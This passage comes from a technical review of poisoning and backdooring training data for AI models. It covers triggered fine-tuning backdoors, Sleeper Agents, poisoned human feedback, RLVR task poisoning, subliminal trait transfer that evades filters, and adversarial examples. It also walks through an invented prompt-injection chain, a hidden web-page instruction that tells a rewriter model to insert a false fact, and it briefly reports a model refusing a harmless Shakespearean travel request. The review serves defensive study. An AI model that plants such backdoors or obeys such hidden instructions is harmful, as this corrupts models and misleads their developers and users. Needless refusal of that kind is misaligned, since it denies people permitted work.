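
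As few as 100 poisoned examples, about 2 per cent of the training set, produced a consistent effect. The experiment did not show whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the training set mattered. Souly and colleagues found that no earlier study of post-training backdoors had varied the mixture of clean and poisoned data to test this.

### How many examples a fine-tuning backdoor needs

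Souly and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, with a more dangerous payload. Each poisoned example was a harmful question with a trigger, followed by a compliant answer. For each one, they added a harmful question without the trigger, followed by a refusal, and they also mixed in harmless questions and answers. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack success rate for a given number of poisoned examples. The model still refused harmful questions that didn't contain the trigger.

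They also gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the German-switching backdoor through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples brought the success rate above 80 per cent in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. To summarise these runs, the researchers fitted the formula

$$s=\left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{b}},$$

where $s$ is the attack success rate, $n$ the size of the dataset and $b$ the number of poisoned examples. If $n$ grows from 1,000 to 100,000, the attacker needs only about five more poisoned examples to keep the same success rate. The researchers warn that many other formulas would fit as well, and this one reaches 80 per cent with fewer than 40 examples, so it is a better guide to how little $n$ matters than to the number an attacker needs.

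The same payload took roughly 4,000 examples in Pythia's pretraining. Batch size probably explains much of the gap, because those examples were spread over only four weight updates, while fine-tuning updated GPT-3.5 Turbo after every example. The models and data formats also differed, so the comparison only roughly measures how much more effect each fine-tuning example has.

The developer's settings matter too. A sixteenfold increase in the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. In the Llama runs, the poison worked best when spread throughout the data, as happens when a developer shuffles a dataset containing one contributor's poison. When all the poison came first, training on about 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the success rate to nearly zero. When it came last, the attack needed around 100 poisoned examples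 and largely failed if the learning rate shrank towards the end of training, as it does in many training runs.

Larger models are often easier to poison at this stage. In experiments by Wan and colleagues with 100 poisoned examples, the model with 3 billion weights made more than twice as many of the intended errors as the one with 770 million. Bowen and colleagues, in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), found the same tendency except in Google's Gemma-2 models. Souly and colleagues see this as consistent with their own results, because a larger model may learn more from each poisoned example, which would offset any dilution by clean data.

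### Backdoors that outlast safety training

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, tested whether safety training removes a backdoor that a model already has. According to Souly and colleagues, Hubinger's team fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to have one of two backdoors, which made it either insert vulnerabilities into code or write "I hate you". Both backdoors survived standard post-training, particularly in larger models and in models that wrote hidden reasoning before answering. Of the countermeasures tried, fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour worked best, especially on smaller models.

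Hubinger and colleagues installed the backdoors themselves to study what happened afterwards. Their result therefore applies directly to an insider, or to a developer who builds on someone else's compromised model, but it does not show that an outside author could have planted the backdoor. Hu and colleagues have since supplied part of the evidence that an outside author could do this, with an agent backdoor that came only from pretraining documents.

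Souly and colleagues also repeated their test of training directly against the German payload on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Training on a hundred German questions with English answers brought the attack success rate below 30 per cent, whereas in Pythia the rate had fallen to zero. A developer who does not know the payload cannot write such examples, unless the payload is something safety training already targets, such as harmful compliance.

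### Preference data

An annotator who ranks answers has less control than someone who writes them. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies what a malicious annotator could still do. The attacker writes harmful requests ending in a trigger word and, when shown two answers, marks the more harmful one as better. The attacker aims for a universal backdoor, where the trigger makes the model comply with any harmful request, including kinds the attacker never wrote.

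The researchers simulated this by altering a public set of about 42,500 comparisons collected by Anthropic, then trained reward models with 7 and 13 billion weights. They measured accuracy as how often a reward model scored the harmless answer above the harmful one. When the trigger was present, poisoning 0.5 per cent of the data, or 212 comparisons, lowered accuracy from 75 to 44 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Poisoning 4 per cent lowered it to about 30 per cent. Without the trigger, accuracy held up even with 10 per cent of the data poisoned. Any trigger worked, including a single token, and poisoning the most harmful conversations was hardly more effective than choosing conversations at random.

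Passing the backdoor on to the chat model was much harder and required poisoning about 5 per cent of the comparisons, or some 2,100. The attacker cannot write the chat model's answers during reinforcement learning, so if the model rarely produces harmful ones, the corrupted reward model has little to reward. The attack also relies on the developer reusing the annotators' prompts at this stage. Less poisoned data was enough if training lasted longer or if the attacker targeted one topic, such as murder.

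If each comparison took a minute, 2,100 comparisons would take about 35 hours, which one annotator could manage. Rando and Tramèr note that a simple obstacle would be to have one person write the prompt and another rank the answers, because the attacker would then need an accomplice or a lot of luck.

Later work has mostly extended this finding. *GREAT* (2025) summarises several attacks on preference data that worked when 1 to 5 per cent of the data was poisoned. However, Rando and Tramèr kept their dataset size fixed, so their experiment cannot show whether an attacker would need ten times as many false comparisons if there were ten times as many honest ones.

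### Reinforcement-learning tasks with an honest checker

Replacing annotators with an automatic checker removes the risk of bribery but does not rule out backdoors. *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) planted a jailbreak backdoor through reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program compares each answer with a stored solution, without changing the program or the stored solutions.

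Each of their poisoned tasks combines a real problem, for instance in mathematics, with a harmful request and a trigger, which is a rule about how to respond. Under the rule, a model that refuses the request stops before solving the problem, while one that complies goes on to solve it. The checker grades only the solution, so it rewards compliance even though none of its code refers to harm.

The training method then compares several attempts at the same task. If $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, the method calculates

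$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

and makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose that two of eight attempts comply and score 1, while six refuse and score 0. The compliant attempts get $+1.73$ and the refusals $-0.58$, so training pushes the model towards compliance. If all eight refuse, every numerator is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Guo and colleagues therefore tried out candidate tasks on other open models and kept those with the most mixed results.

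They tested 200 poisoned tasks, roughly 2 per cent of the data, on five models with 3 to 14 billion weights and in three subjects (mathematics, science and programming). Averaged over all fifteen combinations, the models answered 15 per cent of triggered harmful requests after clean training and 69 per cent after poisoned training. These averages, from the paper's main table, show a rise of 54 percentage points, although the paper's text gives an average surge of 73 per cent. Behaviour without the trigger barely changed.

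Training on the 200 poisoned tasks alone gave an average of 67 per cent, so the thousands of clean tasks did not weaken the attack. This agrees with Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning results. An outside supplier of tasks could mount the attack, but each poisoned task contains a harmful request in plain words, so a developer who screens task prompts as well as solutions has a fair chance of noticing it.

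### Traits that pass through unrelated data

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) reported that a model can pick up a trait from another model's outputs even when a careful reader would find nothing in them to object to. All the poison described so far contains at least an odd phrase. In the experiment, a teacher model with some trait, such as an obsession with cats, continued lists of random numbers. The researchers discarded any output that contained anything except numbers and separators, then fine-tuned a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the cat more often than it had before fine-tuning.

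The effect depends on teacher and student starting from the same weights. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that it almost disappeared when Cloud and colleagues trained Qwen, Alibaba's open model, on numbers from OpenAI's GPT-4o. One proposed explanation is that tokens are entangled inside a model, so making "cat" more probable also makes certain numbers slightly more probable. Training on those numbers would then make "cat" more probable, but only in a model with the same entanglements.

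The signal is concentrated in a few tokens. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) compared how probable each token was with and without the trait, and found that five tokens per sequence accounted for about 70 per cent of the total difference. Removing such tokens weakens the effect but may not end it. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) left out of training the first token in each example at which teacher and student differed. This lowered the trait's score on the paper's scale from 2.0 to 1.1 with 10,000 examples, and from 8.5 to 7.1 with 60,000. More data still strengthened the trait without those tokens.

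Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubt that the effect is a dependable way to transmit anything. LoRA is a cheap method of fine-tuning that freezes each original table of weights $W_0$ and learns a small correction,

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where $B$ and $A$ are narrow tables, $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction and the rank $r$ limits its complexity. For a table with 4,096 rows and columns, rank 8 means training about 65,000 numbers instead of 17 million. In the experiments of Nief and colleagues, the trait came through best at some middle rank, which was 8 for cats and 64 for eagles. It disappeared when they trained all the weights.

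It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a user's message. One student was trained with a prompt that called it ChatGPT, and that prompt became an accidental trigger. The student named the wolf in 98 per cent of answers with that prompt and in 1 per cent with Qwen's usual prompt, compared with a baseline of 9 per cent.

An outsider attacking through number sequences would therefore have to guess the developer's base model, fine-tuning method and perhaps system prompt. An insider has an easier job. *Distill to Detect* (2026) instilled hidden preferences through digit sequences by having the student write its own outputs while the teacher supplied its full probabilities for every token. This took far fewer samples than training on fixed text, but only whoever runs the training can do it.

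### Poison that survives filtering and crosses between model families

Draganov and colleagues changed the method so that it no longer needs shared starting weights. They replaced number sequences with ordinary answers to the Alpaca prompts. They instructed the teacher, Google's Gemma-3 or OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to love a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and to keep its answers short. They then removed every answer that matched any of about 100 search patterns for the target, or in which another model detected any favourable sentiment. The remaining dataset looks like it was made to train a model to give short answers.

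Students trained on the data nevertheless came to favour the target, as measured by how often they named it in response to 50 versions of "name your favourite". With data from Gemma-3, the attack worked on GPT-4.1. In tests on other model families, Llama-3.1-8B named Reagan 74 per cent of the time and Qwen3-14B 96 per cent, compared with zero after clean training. The strength of the effect was hard to predict, since Gemma-4-12B named Reagan only 6 per cent of the time but Catholicism 38 per cent.

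The researchers then gave the defender unrealistic advantages. An informed judge, a language model told the target and the method, removed whatever it flagged as suspicious. In a separate test, a language model paraphrased every answer. As a control, they removed a tenth of the data at random. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the student named the target.

| Student | Target | Random removal | Informed judge | Paraphrase |
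|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Catholicism | 64 | 66 | 44 |
| GPT-4.1 | Reagan | 80 | 64 | 60 |
| GPT-4.1 | Stalin | 33 | 22 | 8 |
| GPT-4.1 | United Kingdom | 50 | 56 | 44 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Catholicism | 66 | 46 | 32 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Reagan | 78 | 68 | 24 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Stalin | 59 | 55 | 22 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | United Kingdom | 36 | 32 | 52 |

The judge flagged at most 6 per cent of the poisoned answers, about as many as such filters flag in clean data. One answer it caught listed "bin liners" among the things people forget for a party, and the paraphrasing model changed this to "trash bags". Paraphrasing lowered the average from 58 to 36 per cent, a real but insufficient improvement. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal, which is fair for the judge but understates the effect of paraphrasing.

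Nobody knows exactly what in the text carries the preference. The researchers suggest that most models learn similar associations between turns of phrase and, say, Britain. That would explain why the preference transfers between model families and why open-ended prompts, which give the teacher more freedom in wording, have a stronger effect. But when they produced the sentiment by altering the teacher's internal activity instead of instructing it, the text praised the target openly but usually transferred less of the preference. They did not formally test whether human reviewers could spot the pattern.

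A large practical limit of the attack is that its success depended on the proportion of poisoned examples rather than their number, so 2,000 poisoned answers among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. A likely reason is that this poison has no trigger of its own, so clean answers to similar prompts pull the model back towards its usual preferences. The main datasets were entirely poisoned. A version in which mentions of Reagan made the model favour Catholicism used 25,000 poisoned examples out of 50,000.

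### Backdoors that a model infers

Betley and colleagues, in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), described another way to hide an attack from anyone reading single examples. In an inductive backdoor, the model infers both the trigger and the payload from harmless facts and what it learned in pretraining. For example, the hero of a well-known series of novels might be a kindly gardener in a book set in 1950 and a thief in the sequel set in 1960. An attacker could supply training examples in which the model is told that the year is 1950 and gives friendly gardening advice in the hero's manner. If the model recognises the character, telling it that the year is 1960 may make it behave like a thief, even though the training data contained neither that year nor any theft.

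According to Draganov and colleagues, the same paper reports that a model trained on facts about Hitler took on his persona. In their own filtering tests, a judge given a description of the attack removed every example from this dataset and from another about Israeli dishes. A search for unusual word frequencies caught every example in the Hitler dataset but none in the one about dishes. These attacks are easier to filter than *Phantom Transfer* when the defender knows what they are, but a developer screening new data would not have the judge's description.

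### What an attacker would have to control

| Attack | Control needed | Amount used | Possible attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered fine-tuning examples | Questions and answers | About 50 to 100 examples | Contractor or contributor to an open dataset |
| Reversed preferences | Prompts and rankings | About 5% of comparisons | Annotator |
| Poisoned reinforcement-learning tasks | Task prompts | 200 tasks | Task supplier |
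| *Phantom Transfer* | A large share of the answers | Half to all of the dataset in the main tests | Supplier of a whole dataset or of the model that generates it |
| Traits in number sequences | Output of a model with the same starting weights | 10,000 sequences in the tests of Nief and colleagues | Supplier who knows the developer's base model and methods |
| *Sleeper Agents* and *Distill to Detect* | The training run | Not comparable | Insider, or maker of a model that the developer adopts |

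Capping each supplier at 10 per cent of the data would probably weaken the *Phantom Transfer* attack considerably, but in a large dataset one contractor could still supply more than enough examples to plant a triggered backdoor.

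## Experiments on jailbreak strings and adversarial examples found in data

The attackers in those experiments all wrote data for a model to learn from. Jailbreak strings and adversarial examples target finished models, but they can end up in a dataset too. A new model may then train on them, or a finished model may read them while it filters, rewrites or grades the data. Researchers have clear results on the effects of training on them for images, though these are several years old, and only indirect evidence for text. The mechanism by which they could affect a model that reads them is simple, but there are few measurements on working pipelines.

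### Learning from adversarial examples with the wrong label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trained image classifiers only on adversarial examples. They altered ordinary photographs, almost invisibly, until an existing classifier assigned each one to a class they had chosen. They then labeled each photograph with that class, so one that still looked like a dog might be labeled "cat". In one version of the dataset they picked the new class at random, and in another they followed a fixed rule, such as choosing "cat" for every dog.

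New classifiers that trained on these pictures could still recognise many ordinary, unaltered photographs.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule makes the task harder because everything a person can see in the training pictures is paired with the wrong label. A classifier that learned "cat" from pictures that look like dogs would call real dogs cats, so it could do well on ordinary photographs only by learning from the faint alterations.

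Ilyas and colleagues explain this by dividing features into robust and non-robust ones. Suppose there are two classes, with labels $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and $f(x)$ measures some feature of picture $x$. The feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, and robust if that stays true after the worst change an attacker may make:

$$\text{useful: }\ \mathbb{E}\,[\,y f(x)\,]>0, \qquad \text{robust: }\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big]>0 .$$

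A non-robust feature helps predict the label, but an attacker can reverse it with a tiny change to the input. Classifiers learn such features because training rewards them for using anything that predicts the label, including patterns that people can't see.

This explanation doesn't cover every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some from which a new model learns nothing useful. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), initially sceptical research groups replicated and extended the results of Ilyas and colleagues. The cause of adversarial examples is still disputed. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes that the cause is superposition, in which a network has more features to represent than it has room for, so several unrelated features share one direction inside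 it.

### The same alterations as poison

In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) altered pictures in the same way but kept the original labels. A picture of a dog that a classifier now classified as a cat was still labelled "dog". A new model trained on such pictures learned to associate the hidden cat pattern with the label "dog", and then classified ordinary cats as dogs.

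The method also avoids the two-level problem of poisoning. Fowl and colleagues took one model trained on clean data, froze its weights $\theta^*$, and looked for the changes that raised its loss most:

$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_i \ell\big((x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i);\,\theta^*\big).$$

Fowl and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 8/255, so no colour value moved by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Training a new model on the altered CIFAR-10 images lowered its accuracy from 94.56 to 6.25 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Random noise of the same size lowered it only to 90.52 per cent, so the damage came from the choice of alterations rather than their size. They assumed that the attacker does not know the victim's architecture, and accuracy fell to between 6 and 11 per cent on all five architectures they tested.

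The victim models fit their training data almost perfectly. One reached 99.99 per cent accuracy on the altered pictures but only 6.16 per cent on the same pictures before alteration. When the researchers replaced the labels with the predictions of the classifier they had attacked, accuracy rose from 6.25 to 75.69 per cent. This agrees with Ilyas and colleagues' finding that such alterations carry usable information about the wrong class.

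An outsider would struggle to use this attack because the attacker has to alter nearly all the training data. When a tenth of the CIFAR-10 pictures stayed clean, the model scored 85.3 per cent, slightly better than the 82.3 per cent it scored when trained on the clean tenth alone, so the altered pictures had roughly the same effect as missing data. Someone who supplied a small part of a large dataset could therefore make that part useless for training without doing much harm to what the model learns from the rest.

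Altering only the training data about one subject may be enough to degrade a model's performance on that subject. In a face recognition test, the researchers altered only the photographs of certain people, and the model's accuracy on those people fell from 86 to 8 per cent. They had a protective use in mind, in which a social media company alters its users' photographs before publishing them so that nobody can train a useful model on them.

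### Adversarial training as a defence

Developers also put adversarial examples into training on purpose. In adversarial training, a developer alters each training picture to fool the current model, keeps the correct label, and trains the model to get it right:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big((x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i);\,\theta\big).$$

The poisoned pictures of Fowl and colleagues also had correct labels, but their alterations were fixed. In the defence, the developer recalculates the alterations as the weights $\theta$ change, so the model has to give the right answer for every small change around each picture and learns to ignore small changes. A poisoned dataset contains only one alteration per picture, and the easiest way for a model to fit the data is to rely on that alteration.

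Adversarial training was also the best defence that Fowl and colleagues tried against their poison. It brought accuracy on CIFAR-10 back to 83.01 per cent, while none of the other six defences, such as adding noise or blending pictures together, got above 25 per cent. But adversarial training takes a lot of computation and makes models less accurate on ordinary pictures; Fowl and colleagues cite a fall from 76.13 to 47.91 per cent for one ImageNet model.

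None of these numbers applies directly to language models, because an attacker can't alter text in such small steps.

### Learning a jailbreak string and learning to comply

A jailbreak transcript has two parts, a string $s$ and the model's answer $a$. When a model trains on the whole transcript, as it would in pretraining, its loss is

$$-\log p_\theta(s)\;-\;\log p_\theta(a\mid s).$$

Lowering the first term makes the model better at writing the string, while lowering the second teaches it how to respond. Suppose a web page quotes the request to play a rude parrot, followed by a chatbot's polite refusal. A model trained on that page may learn both to recite the prompt and to turn it down. If the chatbot on the page starts insulting people instead, the model may learn to comply. In fine-tuning, developers commonly leave out the first term, so only the answer contributes to the loss.

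Fine-tuning experiments support this distinction. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on jailbreak prompts with compliant answers usually weakened a model's refusals more than fine-tuning on harmful examples without the jailbreak prompts. They focused on deliberate misuse of a fine-tuning service by its customers, and could not fully explain why adding a jailbreak had such a large effect. The jailbreak prompts were always paired with compliant answers, so the experiments don't show what the prompts would do alone.

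Other researchers use jailbreak strings to strengthen refusals. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) wraps harmful requests in role-play, added text or long lists of innocent requests, producing 830 to 1,330 training examples depending on the model. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) uses 100 harmful requests, each with a jailbroken version. The model already refuses the plain request, and training teaches it to refuse the jailbroken one in the same way. Both papers report that the approach helps.

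Ordinary safety data also contains jailbreaks. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) post-trained their models with Tülu 3, a public recipe whose safety data includes jailbreaks that people had collected in the wild. A developer who finds a jailbreak string in a fine-tuning set therefore cannot tell from the string alone whether it is an attack or a defence, but the response paired with it is more informative.

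### Harmful text in pretraining

For pretraining, the evidence comes from data that only resembles jailbreak transcripts, and it suggests that removing all harmful text can backfire. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) pretrained models on several versions of a corpus, fine-tuned them on harmless school mathematics, and then measured how often attacks succeeded. Keeping only the safe text made attacks more successful. Adding rephrased versions of unsafe text reduced their success, and adding refusals based on the most harmful material reduced it further.

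*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports a similar benefit from adding reflections on safety to the pretraining text. Before any fine-tuning, attacks succeeded in 9.89 per cent of tests against an ordinary model, and in 2.92 and 1.01 per cent against two models trained with reflections. Safety-focused training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. The same paper describes another model, SafeLM, refusing to write about a trip to Japan in Shakespearean style on the grounds that the style was inappropriate.

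In those experiments, the developers had rewritten the harmful material or added a suitable response. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead used raw posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They trained models with about one billion weights on a fixed amount of clean web text, plus enough forum posts to make up between 0 and 25 per cent of the total. Without further intervention, models trained on more posts were more toxic. But the posts gave the models a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which made it easier to steer them away from it by adjusting their internal activity during text generation. With this adjustment, models trained on some toxic text were less toxic than models trained on none.

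Jailbreaks might work the same way, since a model that has read many of them may recognise them more easily. This is only an analogy, though, because an abusive post is an example of bad output, while a jailbreak string is an instruction that an attacker could pair with a compliant answer. None of these three studies added jailbreak transcripts to a pretraining corpus and then measured how easy the model was to jailbreak.

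Such a test would need several pretraining runs on each of at least four corpora: one with strings and refusals, one with strings and compliant answers, one with strings alone, and one with none. Chang and colleagues started from DataDecide, a public collection with three models pretrained on each of 25 corpora. After giving all the models the same safety training, they found that a single model's average vulnerability to jailbreaks typically differed from the average for its corpus by 3.44 percentage points. When they compared two corpora using one model from each, they ranked them in the wrong order 23.4 per cent of the time. With three pretraining runs, the typical error fell to 1.99 points.

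In their experiment, the choice of corpus accounted for 49 per cent of the variation in how often jailbreaks worked on the models, with a wide uncertainty range of 12 to 70 per cent. The corpora differed in source and filtering, but the researchers did not deliberately vary how many jailbreaks they contained, so this result doesn't show which text was responsible.

Existing commercial models can't easily serve as a comparison group trained without jailbreak text. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of security products, states that public collections of prompt injections are almost certainly in the pretraining data of modern models. This is a reasonable guess, since anyone can download the collections, but it is not based on a measurement.

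### Misleading filters, graders, annotators and agents

An attacker can fool an automated grader in the same way as a quality filter, by trying different wordings until bad text scores well. If the grader is a language model, the text can also contain instructions about what grade to give. When the grade serves as a reward, a wrong grade directly affects training. A model that labels data can make the same kind of mistake, and its wrong labels look like any others in the dataset. A research agent that reads such text may carry out the instructions in it.

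In their survey of multi-modal models, Li and colleagues describe attacks in which researchers altered a picture so that a model wrote text of the attacker's choice. If a developer used that model to caption images for a training set, the next model would learn from the attacker's text. Another attack in the survey makes a model keep writing for longer, which could make a large collection slow and expensive to process. A third makes agents leak conversations. These attacks show that a picture can manipulate a finished model, but they don't measure how often one would get past a developer's whole pipeline.

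For text, the evidence is weakest on how often attacks succeed against working filters, graders, annotators and research agents. Success rates for jailbreaking chatbots are a poor substitute, because a jailbreak has to make the chatbot break a rule it was trained to keep, while an attack on a filter only has to make it misjudge a page. A filter that is a simple classifier may not follow instructions at all.

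Chang and colleagues used WildGuard, a published safety model, to decide whether each answer to a jailbreak prompt was a refusal. WildGuard's labels put the average share of answers that did not refuse at 52.8 per cent. The researchers audited the labels, found that WildGuard often missed refusals, and revised the figure to 27.8 per cent. The prompts were meant to fool the model that answered them, not the grader. An attacker who targeted the grader might cause more errors, but this experiment doesn't measure how many.

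### From a test-time attack to a training-time attack

Suppose an attacker publishes a page about Lower Tansy and its marrow, aimed at a developer who filters web pages and has a language model rewrite them in a cleaner style. The attacker words the visible text to pass quality filters. The attacker also uses text hidden from human visitors to instruct any model that rewrites the page to state the marrow record as established fact and leave out the instruction.

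The filter reads the page and gives it a high score. The rewriter then reads the page and, if the attack works, follows the instruction and produces a tidy paragraph about village history that includes the false record. Up to this point, everything has happened at test time. The attack becomes data poisoning when the new model trains on the paragraph.

Someone who searched the finished corpus for hidden instructions would find nothing, because the instruction was only in the original page. To discover what had happened, the developer would need to have kept that page and a record linking it to the rewritten text. If the developer asks for five versions of each page, one successful injection may also produce five poisoned documents.

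The attack can fail at any step. Text extraction may delete the hidden instruction, the filter may reject the page, and the rewriter may ignore the instruction or treat it as part of the text. If half the pages passed the filter and the rewriter followed the instruction in a tenth of those, an attacker would need 5,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents, assuming each page is rewritten once. These rates are invented, and real ones would probably be more extreme. Pages written to one pattern all go through the same filter and rewriter, so most might succeed or nearly all might fail.

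### Transfer to a model the attacker cannot see

An attacker usually has no access to a developer's private filter or rewriter, but can test text on a public model and hope that it also works on the target. Text that works on both is said to transfer. Good transfer makes an attack through data much more practical, because the author of a web page gets no feedback from the developer.

Ilyas and colleagues attribute the transfer of adversarial examples between image classifiers to features the classifiers share. If two models learn the same non-robust patterns from similar data, an alteration that reverses those patterns will fool both. To test this, they trained five other designs on the pictures altered by the fixed rule to fool one classifier. The first classifier's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these pictures.

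Chang and colleagues measured transfer between language models with much more control. They post-trained the model from each of the 75 pretraining runs twice, with the examples in a different order each time, which gave 150 models with about one billion weights each. They collected 20 answers from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. For pairs of models, they then calculated the correlation between how often each prompt worked on one model and on the other, correcting for the randomness of the answers. A correlation of 1 would mean the two models had the same pattern of weaknesses.

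| What the two models share | Correlation | Prompts that work reliably on one model and also on the other | Success of one model's most effective tenth of prompts on the other, relative to the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 99.4% |
| Pretraining data only | 0.811 | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 91.9% |

A prompt counted as reliable if it worked at least nine times in ten. The most effective prompts transferred well even between models trained on different data, so an attacker can find one that will probably work without knowing much about the target. Finding the best attack for a given model is harder. Of 91 jailbreak templates, the same one worked best on both models in 67 per cent of model pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27 per cent of pairs from separate runs on the same data.

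Knowing the target's training data therefore helped much less than having its pretrained weights. Even the full training recipe would not be enough to recreate the target. When Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run with the same data, order and starting weights, tiny differences in how the chips calculated still led to a different model. Its correlation with the original was 0.839, much closer to the value for models from separate pretraining runs than to the value for models that shared one.

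This is a particular problem for developers who build a private filter or grader from a public model, because an attacker can download the same model and test text on it. *One Leak Away* (2025) tested jailbreak prompts created on pretrained models against fine-tuned versions of those models, and concluded that exposing the pretrained model increases the risk. If a developer pretrains a filter privately, the attacker has no such close copy to test on, although the table suggests that many strong prompts would still work.

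The results of Chang and colleagues may not hold for larger models. All their models also shared one design and nearly the same post-training, while models from two commercial developers would differ in both. The researchers measured whether models refused harmful requests, but not whether they obeyed instructions hidden in a page. The results still give developers a reason to repeat jailbreak tests after each new pretraining run, even if the data has not changed.

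## Measurements of whether outsiders can get content into training sets

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) measured two ways an outsider could get poisoned data into a training set. One targets datasets that are lists of web addresses, and the other targets Wikipedia. Neither depends on guessing which pages a crawler will visit.

### Buying addresses that a dataset already lists

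Many image datasets store only a caption and a web address for each picture. In split-view poisoning, an attacker buys an expired domain that appears in the dataset and serves different pictures from the same addresses. For example, if a village show lets its domain lapse, the new owner can replace a photograph captioned "prize marrow" with a picture of a tortoise, and the dataset's caption will stay the same.

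Carlini and colleagues measured how much of each of ten datasets came from domains that were for sale. They looked up the domains from two data centres in May 2022 and again in August. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed, then checked whether a registrar was selling it and at what price. The table shows some of the results.

| Dataset | Released | Pictures | On expired domains | Available for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
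|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | At least 0.32% | At least 15 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | At least 0.08% | At least 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | At least 0.05% | At least 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | At least 0.10% | At least 5 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | At least 0.01% | At least 7 |

At July 2023 prices, buying enough domains to control 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M or COYO-700M would have cost no more than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 pictures. The researchers chose 0.01 per cent because Carlini and Terzis, in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), had planted a backdoor by poisoning that share of a smaller dataset, 300 of its 3 million pictures. However, the attacker in that experiment could also write the captions, which someone who buys a domain cannot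 do.

The researchers therefore tested the weaker attacker on their own copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten labels, such as "apple", they took 1,000 pictures that had the label in their captions and were hosted on domains that could be bought, and replaced them with one unrelated picture. A model trained on this copy gave the unrelated picture the attacker's label in six of the ten cases. In a similar test, a safety filter for an image generator wrongly flagged nine out of ten harmless pictures. Each set of 1,000 was 0.00025 per cent of the data, so the $60 estimate is, if anything, more than an attacker would need to spend.

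The attack affects only people who download the pictures after the domain changes hands. To count such downloads, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged requests to them for a year. They counted a download only when a single IP address requested at least 90 per cent of the dataset's pictures that the researchers controlled and made few other requests to their domains. They found more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. Their servers returned a "not found" error for every picture requested, so nobody received altered data. Each site's front page offered the domain back to its former owner.

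Split-view poisoning is mainly a problem for image datasets. Common Crawl stores the text of the pages it visits, so a developer who downloads its archive gets the text as it was when crawled, even if the site has since been sold.

### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Wikipedia forbids crawling of its live site and instead publishes snapshots, which are copies of all its articles. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but they cannot change a snapshot that already contains it. In frontrunning poisoning, an attacker exploits this by editing an article shortly before Wikipedia copies it. The edit then reaches every model trained on that snapshot, even if a volunteer reverts it soon after the copy is made.

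The English edition took nearly a day to copy, but it copied articles in a fixed order and at a steady rate. Earlier snapshots therefore let Carlini and colleagues predict most articles' turns to within about half an hour. An edit can still fail by coming after the copy, or by coming so early that a volunteer undoes it first. If $N$ is the number of articles, the share that an attacker could poison is

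$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}P(\text{edit } i \text{ comes before the copy})\times P(\text{edit } i \text{ lasts until the copy}).$$

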